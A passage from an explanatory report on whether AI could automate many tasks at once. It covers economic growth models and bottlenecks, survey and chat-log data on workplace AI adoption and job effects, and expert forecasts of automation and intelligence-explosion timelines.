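A is what a unit of capital produces in a year (0.5), δ is the share of capital that wears out each year (0.1), ρ is how much people discount the future (0.04), and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over consuming little now and more later (2). Even if all work is automated abruptly, the economy grows only as fast as people save and build capital. At 18% a year, output doubles in just over four years. That would transform the world within a generation, but it is far slower than the jumps in the table, which assume that the necessary machines already exist. With a fixed stock of capital, full automation doubles output in one of Korinek and Suh's examples and raises it elevenfold in another with more capital.

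Epoch AI's *GATE* combines several of these limits. Tasks complement one another, as in the other models, and the user can choose between two extremes: displaced workers either move freely to the remaining tasks or never work again. The default is free movement, which the paper acknowledges may be aggressive. Output also depends on physical capital and on something in fixed supply, such as land. With an exponent of 0.6 on the work done by people and AI, a tenfold increase in that work would raise output only about fourfold until investment caught up. Building capital quickly costs extra in the model, which slows that investment.

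*GATE* leaves out discoveries that AI might make outside its own hardware and software, so it could underestimate growth. It also doesn't distinguish cognitive tasks from physical ones, even though robotics has progressed more slowly, so it could be too optimistic.

### Which tasks would hold back output

Takeoff concerns cognitive work, so physical work is the most obvious kind to lag. AI could complete a capability takeoff while people still did nearly all the building, cleaning and nursing. In roughly this case, Jones and Tonetti's model has output rising by 18%, or by about 48% if office workers move into manual jobs. Coey suggests the gain could be larger, because people and AI may do a lagging task together. For example, an AI could guide an inexperienced person through a boiler repair, making the bottleneck more productive before any robot can take over.

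Robots would remove more of the limit, but factories have to build them first. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of advanced industrial robots at around $100,000 each. They observe that China's economy grew about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and peaked at around 15%. Explosive growth would therefore require building things about twice as fast as the best example in history. Land and energy leave plenty of room for growth, since only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up and the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use.

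Some tasks will stay with people because of law or preference. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages rising even after AI can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu add work that people must supervise because they can't trust AI to do it alone. They doubt that regulation would hold back growth for decades, because countries would lose so much money by restricting AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery, but smugglers got both out.

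The number of tasks reserved for people matters less than how much other work depends on them. If every construction project needs a human inspector's signature, a shortage of inspectors limits all construction, whereas a shortage of human musicians limits only concerts, even if people insist on them. Most growth models treat every task as essential to everything, so they overstate how much many reserved tasks would limit output. Even in the strict case, if workers could move freely between tasks, reserving 5% of tasks for people would still allow output to rise twentyfold. But once AI had done all it could, growth would slow to the rate at which people improved at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

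Research is the remaining kind of bottleneck, and it matters most for later growth because progress on the others depends on it. A chemist with unlimited ideas still has to wait for reactions, a drug company has to follow patients for years, and an AI company needs chips for its experiments. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test, and recent models have shown the least progress in this kind of judgement.

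### Whether AI can speed up the last tasks

Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument that AI which has automated 90% of tasks will speed up work on the last 10%. Companies would also have a very strong incentive to direct their research at whatever AI still couldn't do, as Coey expects. In the strict case with free movement, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises output by about 1% when people still do everything, but by 11% when AI already does 90%. The absolute gain is about 110 times as large, because output is already ten times as large by then.

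Whether more effort would bring quick results depends on whether research needs more than labour. Suppose the last 10% of tasks would take 20 years to automate at the old pace of research. If research needs only labour, AI also does 90% of research tasks, and scientists move to the rest, then research starts out ten times as fast and speeds up as AI takes over more. Automating the last tasks then takes one year. But if research also depends on experiments and computing power, so that ten times as much labour raises its output by only 78%, as in the middle of the range that METR's Kwa considers, it takes nine years. Davidson is right that bottlenecks would ease faster than past trends suggest, but automating the last tasks could still take most of a decade.

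The reply also assumes that AI can do about the same share of research as of other work. If AI automated 90% of the economy but only half of the research needed to automate the rest, that research would start out only twice as fast. Faster research wouldn't help automate tasks that the law reserves for humans, although the growing cost of reserving them might change voters' minds.

### When output would jump

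With growth at 2% a year, the 18% gain from automating a third of the economy equals about eight years of earlier progress. Even if it arrived all at once, it would be too small to be included in AI Impacts' study of past technologies. The 48% gain equals about 20 years. A large discontinuity, equal to at least a century of earlier progress, would require output to rise about sevenfold in one step. In the strict case with free movement, AI would have to automate 86% of all tasks at once, including physical ones, and people would have to move to the remaining tasks immediately.

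Near-simultaneous gains across fields could therefore make economic output jump if the remaining tasks were few or easy to do without, displaced workers could do them, and there were already enough chips and robots to run AI at scale. A jump is most plausible if one missing skill had held back a large part of the economy for years while companies built data centres, because the capacity would then exist when AI gained the skill. If any of these conditions fails, the same advance in AI would raise output less or more slowly. With too few machines, growth depends on how quickly people can build more, as in Korinek and Suh's 18% a year. If workers can't move to the remaining tasks and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, even 99% automation may raise output only about sevenfold in total.

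AI could have large effects of other kinds even if it raised output only modestly. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. Production requires every link in the chain to hold, while an attacker has to break only one. A system that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

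## Records of use, adoption and employment

People adopt a new technology gradually, and some never do, but the economic models mostly assume that businesses hand a task to AI once it can do it. Surveys of workers, logs of chatbot conversations and employment statistics give some idea of how far adoption had gone by late 2026.

### How widely people use AI at work

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for their occupation, picked the ones they did, and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

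Bick and colleagues describe workers' use of AI as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. For every task, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI.

Google's records look similar. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted almost 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026 and matched the work-related ones to occupations and tasks. They found at least 50 users in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of US workers. In the median occupation with any substantial use, people used Gemini for 21% of the tasks. Only 3% of all occupations had use on three quarters or more of their tasks. A task counted if at least 25 people worldwide had used Gemini for it, so the 21% includes tasks with very little use.

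Even companies that have taken up AI enthusiastically use it little or not at all for some of their work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined heavy users of Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot, in three industries. Activities that make up an estimated 37% of the work in banking, 47% in consulting and 57% in manufacturing were missing from the chats or made up less than 0.05% of them. These activities include physical work, such as assembling products, but also negotiating contracts. The data exclude AI features built into programs such as Word, so the true shares are probably smaller.

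### Coding, writing and the rest

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) classed 35% of conversations on the Claude website as computing and mathematical work, mainly coding. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Anthropic sees this decline as a normal adoption curve, in which early users concentrate on coding and later ones bring a wider range of work. However, some coding had moved to Claude Code, an agent for programmers whose traffic Anthropic counts separately.

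In *Working with AI*, an earlier Microsoft study, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also found use broadening. They classified conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. The number of kinds of activity needed to cover three quarters of what users were trying to do rose from 20 in the first month to 28 in the last. Anthropic first found Claude in use for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, and Iscenko and colleagues cite a later figure of 49%. This increase is weaker evidence of broadening than it looks, because the later figure combines several reports and so would tend to rise even if people's habits stayed the same.

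Writing is the most common use outside coding. It accounted for 40% of work-related use in a study of ChatGPT conversations, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025). Almost a quarter of M365 Copilot prompts are requests for help with editing text.

Chat logs make use look more concentrated than it is. When someone polishes a paragraph, the log usually doesn't show whether that person is a lawyer drafting a contract or a scientist writing up results, so a classifier labels both as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into that category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O\*NET lists editing as a task. The ten largest tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs of three companies, but only 22% in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

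The share of work that people hand over completely also differs between the logs. In Google's data, attempts to automate a task from start to finish make up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Those data exclude the contents of paid business traffic and Google's own coding agent, where one would expect the most automation. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reports that a typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Users of Claude Code leave more decisions to the AI even when both products run the same model, so a change of product can increase delegation without a better model.

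Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of its users on how much of their work AI could do. Answers about the present varied a lot by occupation, but the increase they expected over the next year was nearly uniform. Construction managers expected about as much progress as software engineers did. This fits with broad, simultaneous gains, but the respondents were regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing, and may have been extrapolating from the same news about AI.

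### Effects on jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs. The two organizations suggest AI as a possible cause.

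Estimates like this depend heavily on the assumed trend. The institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier arrived at twice the number. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the main white-collar sectors' 1.9% annual growth from 2015 to 2019 out to 2026 and found employment about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend. If growth would have slowed to 1.5% a year anyway, the shortfall would be about 2 million. Comparing employment with a trend also doesn't show what caused the difference.

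The timing suggests that AI wasn't the only cause of the decline in office jobs. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too early for businesses to have reorganised around it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also mentions companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Output in these sectors has kept growing with fewer workers, as one would expect if AI were doing some of the work, but shedding surplus staff would have the same effect.

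A stronger design compares occupations that use AI heavily with those that don't, before and after AI arrived. This controls for anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found no detectable effect on employment, but they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations, which they attribute to AI.

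Both results are uncertain. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure with Claude's chat logs, and Bick and colleagues list the Edlich and Slok paper among those whose measure is likely to be inaccurate. Misclassifying occupations tends to hide a real effect. The wage decline was also largest among service workers, at 24.3%, although many service occupations use AI very little, so something else may have held back their pay.

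An occupation can also become harder to enter while its total employment stays level. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college subjects are to AI. It reports that for the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Comparing subjects rules out a general slump as the explanation, but a slump in technology hiring alone could still affect computer science graduates more than others.

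Other evidence also suggests that any effect is on hiring. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* reports that employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed roles has declined modestly since late 2022, while employment of prime-age workers in the same roles has been largely stable. Personnel executives cited by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, see AI's influence more in jobs that companies merge or never fill. Several other studies that Iscenko and colleagues review found no effect or judged it too early to tell.

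All these effects are small compared with what a takeoff would involve. Even if AI had caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be under 1% of the US labour force.

### Where capability and use diverge

If people adopted AI wherever it worked best, use would follow measured capability. The table compares the two in three occupations. The first column of figures shows the share of AI answers that workers in the broader occupational group judged acceptable in the MIT survey. The second shows the share of workers Bick and colleagues would expect to use AI, based on a rating of how much language models could speed up their tasks. The third shows the share who actually use it.

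| Occupation | Acceptable answers in its group | Expected use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and computer systems administrators | 56% | 57% | 82% |
| Special education teachers | 61% | 39% | 71% |
| Medical secretaries | 64% | 61% | 17% |

In these three occupations, AI is used less where it is more capable. Three occupations are weak evidence, and the MIT figures cover only tasks that seemed suitable for a language model, but clerical jobs in general show the same gap between capability and use. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic found Claude proficient in large parts of data entry keyers' work, after adjusting for how often it succeeded. Yet only 27% of them use AI, about half the expected share.

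Bick and colleagues explain such gaps with a simple rule. A worker adopts AI for a task if

productivity gain > task barrier + personal barrier + individual variation

Task barriers affect everyone who does the task. A medical secretary handles confidential records, follows fixed procedures and may need an employer's permission to use a chatbot. A teacher can draft a lesson plan with AI without asking anyone. Occupations with surprisingly high use tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. Bick and colleagues consider these explanations plausible but didn't test them directly.

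Liability and the consequences of mistakes are probably barriers too. About 5% of the people who prescribe treatments or medical devices use AI for that task, a fifth of the expected share. Among those who research laws and precedents, 50% use AI for it, nearly twice the expected share. A bad prescription may harm a patient before anyone notices, whereas a lawyer can look up a case before citing it.

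Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. Suppose a document takes an hour to write, AI gets it right 64% of the time, and a person has to redo every failure from scratch. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average document takes 37 minutes, a large saving. If a careful medical check takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 67 minutes, which is longer than writing the document without AI. With a check that long, AI would save time only if it was right more than 75% of the time.

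Fitting AI into a business also takes work. Evaluating data in a bank may require access to internal records and tools built for particular procedures, which a general chatbot lacks. A Census Bureau survey of firms in 2026, reported by TechInformed, found that 57% of those using AI in any business function used it in only one to three functions. Using it in more functions may require reorganising how people work together, which takes management time and temporarily disrupts production.

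However, some people, or some workplaces, use AI for far more tasks than others do. The task itself explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Also accounting for who the worker is raises this to 44%, and age, sex, race and education explain very little of the difference.

### Gradual effects or stored-up capability

This evidence could mean that AI's effects will arrive gradually however fast its abilities improve, because each business has to overcome the barriers for itself. Among people who use AI at work, the average time spent with it each week stayed flat from late 2024 to May 2026, even though models improved greatly. But hours of use are a poor measure of work done by agents, because someone who replaces 13 rounds of chat with one prompt spends less time with AI while handing over more of the work.

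On the opposite reading, slow adoption stores up capability that businesses could later put to use quickly. Suppose the productivity gain a company needs before it adopts an AI tool varies across companies, spread evenly from zero to 50%. As the tool's benefit rises from 10% to 30%, the share of companies using it rises steadily from 20% to 60%. Now suppose a privacy rule adds costs that raise the gain every company needs by 40 percentage points. No company adopts the tool as its benefit rises to 30%, but if the government then repeals the rule, 60% of companies have reason to adopt it at once.

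Some conditions for a rapid catch-up already exist. More than a million companies use M365 Copilot, and a supplier can put a better model into a product they already have without anyone installing new machinery. Tomlinson and colleagues note that generative AI also spread faster in its first years than the personal computer or the internet did. Experience with AI seems to carry over from task to task. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's use of AI on other tasks rises by ten percentage points, the chance that they use it for a given task rises by about 5.5 points. They tried to separate this effect from general enthusiasm for AI by looking at whether a worker's other tasks were ones for which most people use it. Their method still assumes that enthusiasts don't gravitate to such tasks within the same occupation.

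Full adoption of today's AI tools would bring a large gain for a single technology, but far less than explosive growth. If AI makes a worker 25% more productive at a task and a fifth of the people doing that task use AI, output of the task rises by 5%. If everyone used AI, output would rise by 25%.

Part of the apparent reserve of unused AI capability may also not exist. In some jobs, AI can do the parts but not the whole, as in Epoch AI's test on its own work. Low adoption there partly reflects what AI still can't do, and changing the rules wouldn't give it that ability.

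The slow adoption of assistants is weak evidence about how businesses would respond to AI that could do whole jobs. An assistant is useful only if people change how they work around it. A company could give a fully capable AI worker an account and a list of duties, as it would a new employee, with less reorganising and a much larger saving. Adoption could so be far quicker than it has been so far in jobs where the employer is free to decide. Where the law requires a licensed person to sign prescriptions, AI could not take over prescribing until the law changed.

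## Expert surveys and forecasts of when many tasks will be automated

Someone who expects AI to reach human level in all fields at about the same time should predict similar dates for very different kinds of work. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the predicted dates for different tasks were decades apart. In several forecasts from November 2026, however, AI reaches expert level in nearly all cognitive work within a few years, soon after it takes over AI research.

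### Every task and every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group estimated the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the same questions to 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each outcome.

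| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The two questions described nearly the same state, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Both were about what machines could do, whether or not employers used them, and both excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A consistent forecaster would give about the same date for both.

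Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents gave dates for four particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

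If hard cases are the explanation, most researchers don't really believe in simultaneous arrival. Someone who did would barely change their forecast after thinking of a difficult job, because they would expect machines to match humans at that job at about the same time as at the others. However, the gap is a poor estimate of the spread in arrival dates, because different people answered the two questions and smaller changes of wording also had large effects. In 2023, for example, people who named a year for a given probability put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away.

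Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a reason why part of the gap could be real. He predicts that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. If the researchers had only well-specified tasks in mind, they could consistently expect occupations to take longer, although 69 years is a very long time for AI not to learn the rest of the work.

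The surveys also show that researchers came to expect automation to happen over a shorter period. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date by which it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Dates that are already close have less room to move, but the expected gap between the first tasks being automated and the last still shrank considerably. Researchers did not become more confident of an intelligence explosion, though. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of being able to do every task.

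### Which predictions came true

In both surveys, researchers also estimated when particular tasks would become feasible. Some of these forecasts were far too slow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous open questions in mathematics. Other forecasts were too fast. Robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed were still a prediction for 2027 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate between two AI researchers that Patel (2026) published on 27 November.

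| Task | Forecast date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 (2016 survey) | Not yet |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at secondary school | 2026 (2016 survey) | Done by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 (2016 survey) | Very probably done, since AI has solved far harder problems |
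| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | Done |
| Choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 (2016 survey) | Proofs done; choosing what to prove is still weak |

The researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates. In 2016, they expected robots to fold laundry 38 years before AI could do research-level mathematics. If the prediction for 2027 is right, robots will fold laundry about a year after AI solves its first Millennium Prize problem. This shows that the wide spread in the surveys rested partly on wrong guesses about which tasks are hard for machines, though one pair of tasks isn't evidence that all fields will be automated at around the same time.

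The researchers also expected their own job to be among the last to be automated. In 2016, they estimated that AI research would be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, and truck driving in only 10 to 13. In 2023, the occupations they named as likely to be among the last fell under computing and mathematics more often than any other category.

Forecasters with detailed models have also made large mistakes. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was 200%. That assumption relied mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task. Over ten years, efficiency would improve 14-fold at 30% a year and about 59,000-fold at 200%. The difference is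 3.6 orders of magnitude, nearly as large as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap between partial and full automation.

### The assumption behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI companies focus on automating coding, and by early 2027 their systems can replace software engineers. AI then takes over AI research and soon afterwards surpasses people at everything else.

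The dates fall close together because AI research is the only field whose automation speeds up progress in all the others. Suppose AI would normally match experts in accounting at the start of 2029, law at the start of 2032 and management at the start of 2037. If AI takes over its own research at the start of 2028 and progress becomes ten times as fast, the waits of one, four and nine years shrink to about one, five and 11 months. AI then matches experts in all three fields by the end of 2028, although management is no easier relative to accounting than before.

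This route to simultaneous arrival differs from the one that starts with broad pretraining. It requires progress in AI research to carry over to all the fields, and the research to keep accelerating after people stop doing it, but the fields don't have to be equally hard.

The team that wrote the AI 2027 scenario thought it was on the fast side. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by team member Alexander, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

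### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later and then earlier. The milestones in the table differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is mid-2028 |
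| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

Some of these changes came from new data and some from judgement. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for fully automated coding from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to automated coding, and they began to rely more on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

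The November revision followed a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

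They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The second milestone would therefore follow the first within months, whereas Davidson estimated in 2023 that a takeoff of under a year had only about a 15% chance.

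Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods extend the same short trend at a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would imply that AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

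Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's findings. Davidson finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed from extra AI labour rules out the view that labour barely matters, but a shortage of chips for experiments, or algorithms that help only at larger scale, could still slow research later. If either limit held research to its normal pace, accounting, law and management in the example above would still be automated years apart.

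### How well the scenario has matched events

AI progress has been ahead of *AI 2027* on some measures and behind it on others. An earlier review by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, according to comments on the blog Second Thoughts. The extra productivity that AI gave researchers was only 17% of the predicted amount. A critic pointed out that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. AI companies' revenue was then at 80% of the prediction and has since passed it. By November, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

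Naam finds a large shortfall on another measure, the length of the tasks that AI can finish with 80% reliability. The scenario's tasks are more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. Both findings could be correct, since AI might speed up research a great deal by doing many short, well-defined tasks. But the shortfall would matter most in the later part of the scenario, which depends on AI running whole projects without people.

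### Patel's case for 2030

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade away". By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was struck by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the progress has been on well-defined problems, and models are still poor at asking new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want whatever makes models better and don't need a theory of why it works. So a system that tries thousands of ideas and checks each result could achieve a lot without good judgement about which questions are deep.

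That system would be narrow at first. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as a video editor. Patel answers that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so this would take roughly a sixfold speed-up, three times what METR estimated at Anthropic.

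Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't game and building the data to train for it. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as prediction error on unseen text or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also paid for a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the gains than better model designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in law or medicine. The study is useful evidence about pretraining, but developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, and the study doesn't show that AI could replace that material.

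Patel's forecast has two steps that could fail separately. If AI still can't match the best AI researchers by the end of 2028, the comparison with mathematics was misleading. If AI does take over AI research but still can't edit videos or run a legal case a year or two later, then better research methods don't carry over as widely as Patel thinks. Recent models score near chance at choosing between research proposals, which is a reason to doubt the first step unless AI can make up for choosing poorly by trying every idea.

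### Erdil's case for a later date

Ege Erdil, who made the case for explosive growth with Besiroglu and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In 2025, Erdil told Patel that AI able to do all remote work might arrive around 2045, so this forecast has also moved earlier.

In the November debate, Erdil traced the main disagreement to the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI could keep improving itself over many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this and puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo, the other participant, puts it above 50%.

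An older argument for a slow transition also draws on history. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which took more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at around the same time. If AI is similar, very capable systems will be only one of many things an economy needs before it can automate all its work.

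Some forecasters expect automation sooner than Patel does, and others expect it later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far.

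| Forecaster | AI matches or beats the best AI researchers | AI surpasses people in general |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028, for white-collar work |
| Christiano | No date given here | One-in-three chance within a year |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No date given here |
| Patel | Within a couple of years | By 2030 |
| Erdil | No date given here | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
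| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | No date given here | 50% by 2047, for every task |

Some of the disagreement in the last column comes from different definitions. For example, "every task" includes physical work, which the AI Futures Project leaves out.

Progress at AI companies during 2027 will test the reasoning behind the 20% estimate, though no single event could refute the estimate itself. If research keeps accelerating well beyond METR's factor of two while computing power grows little, Erdil's main doubt will look mistaken. If the speed-up stalls near two even as AI does more of the research, Patel and the AI Futures Project will no longer have the mechanism that brings their dates together. Erdil has also made two predictions for 2027 that anyone can check: robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, and AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam,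 a large online games shop.
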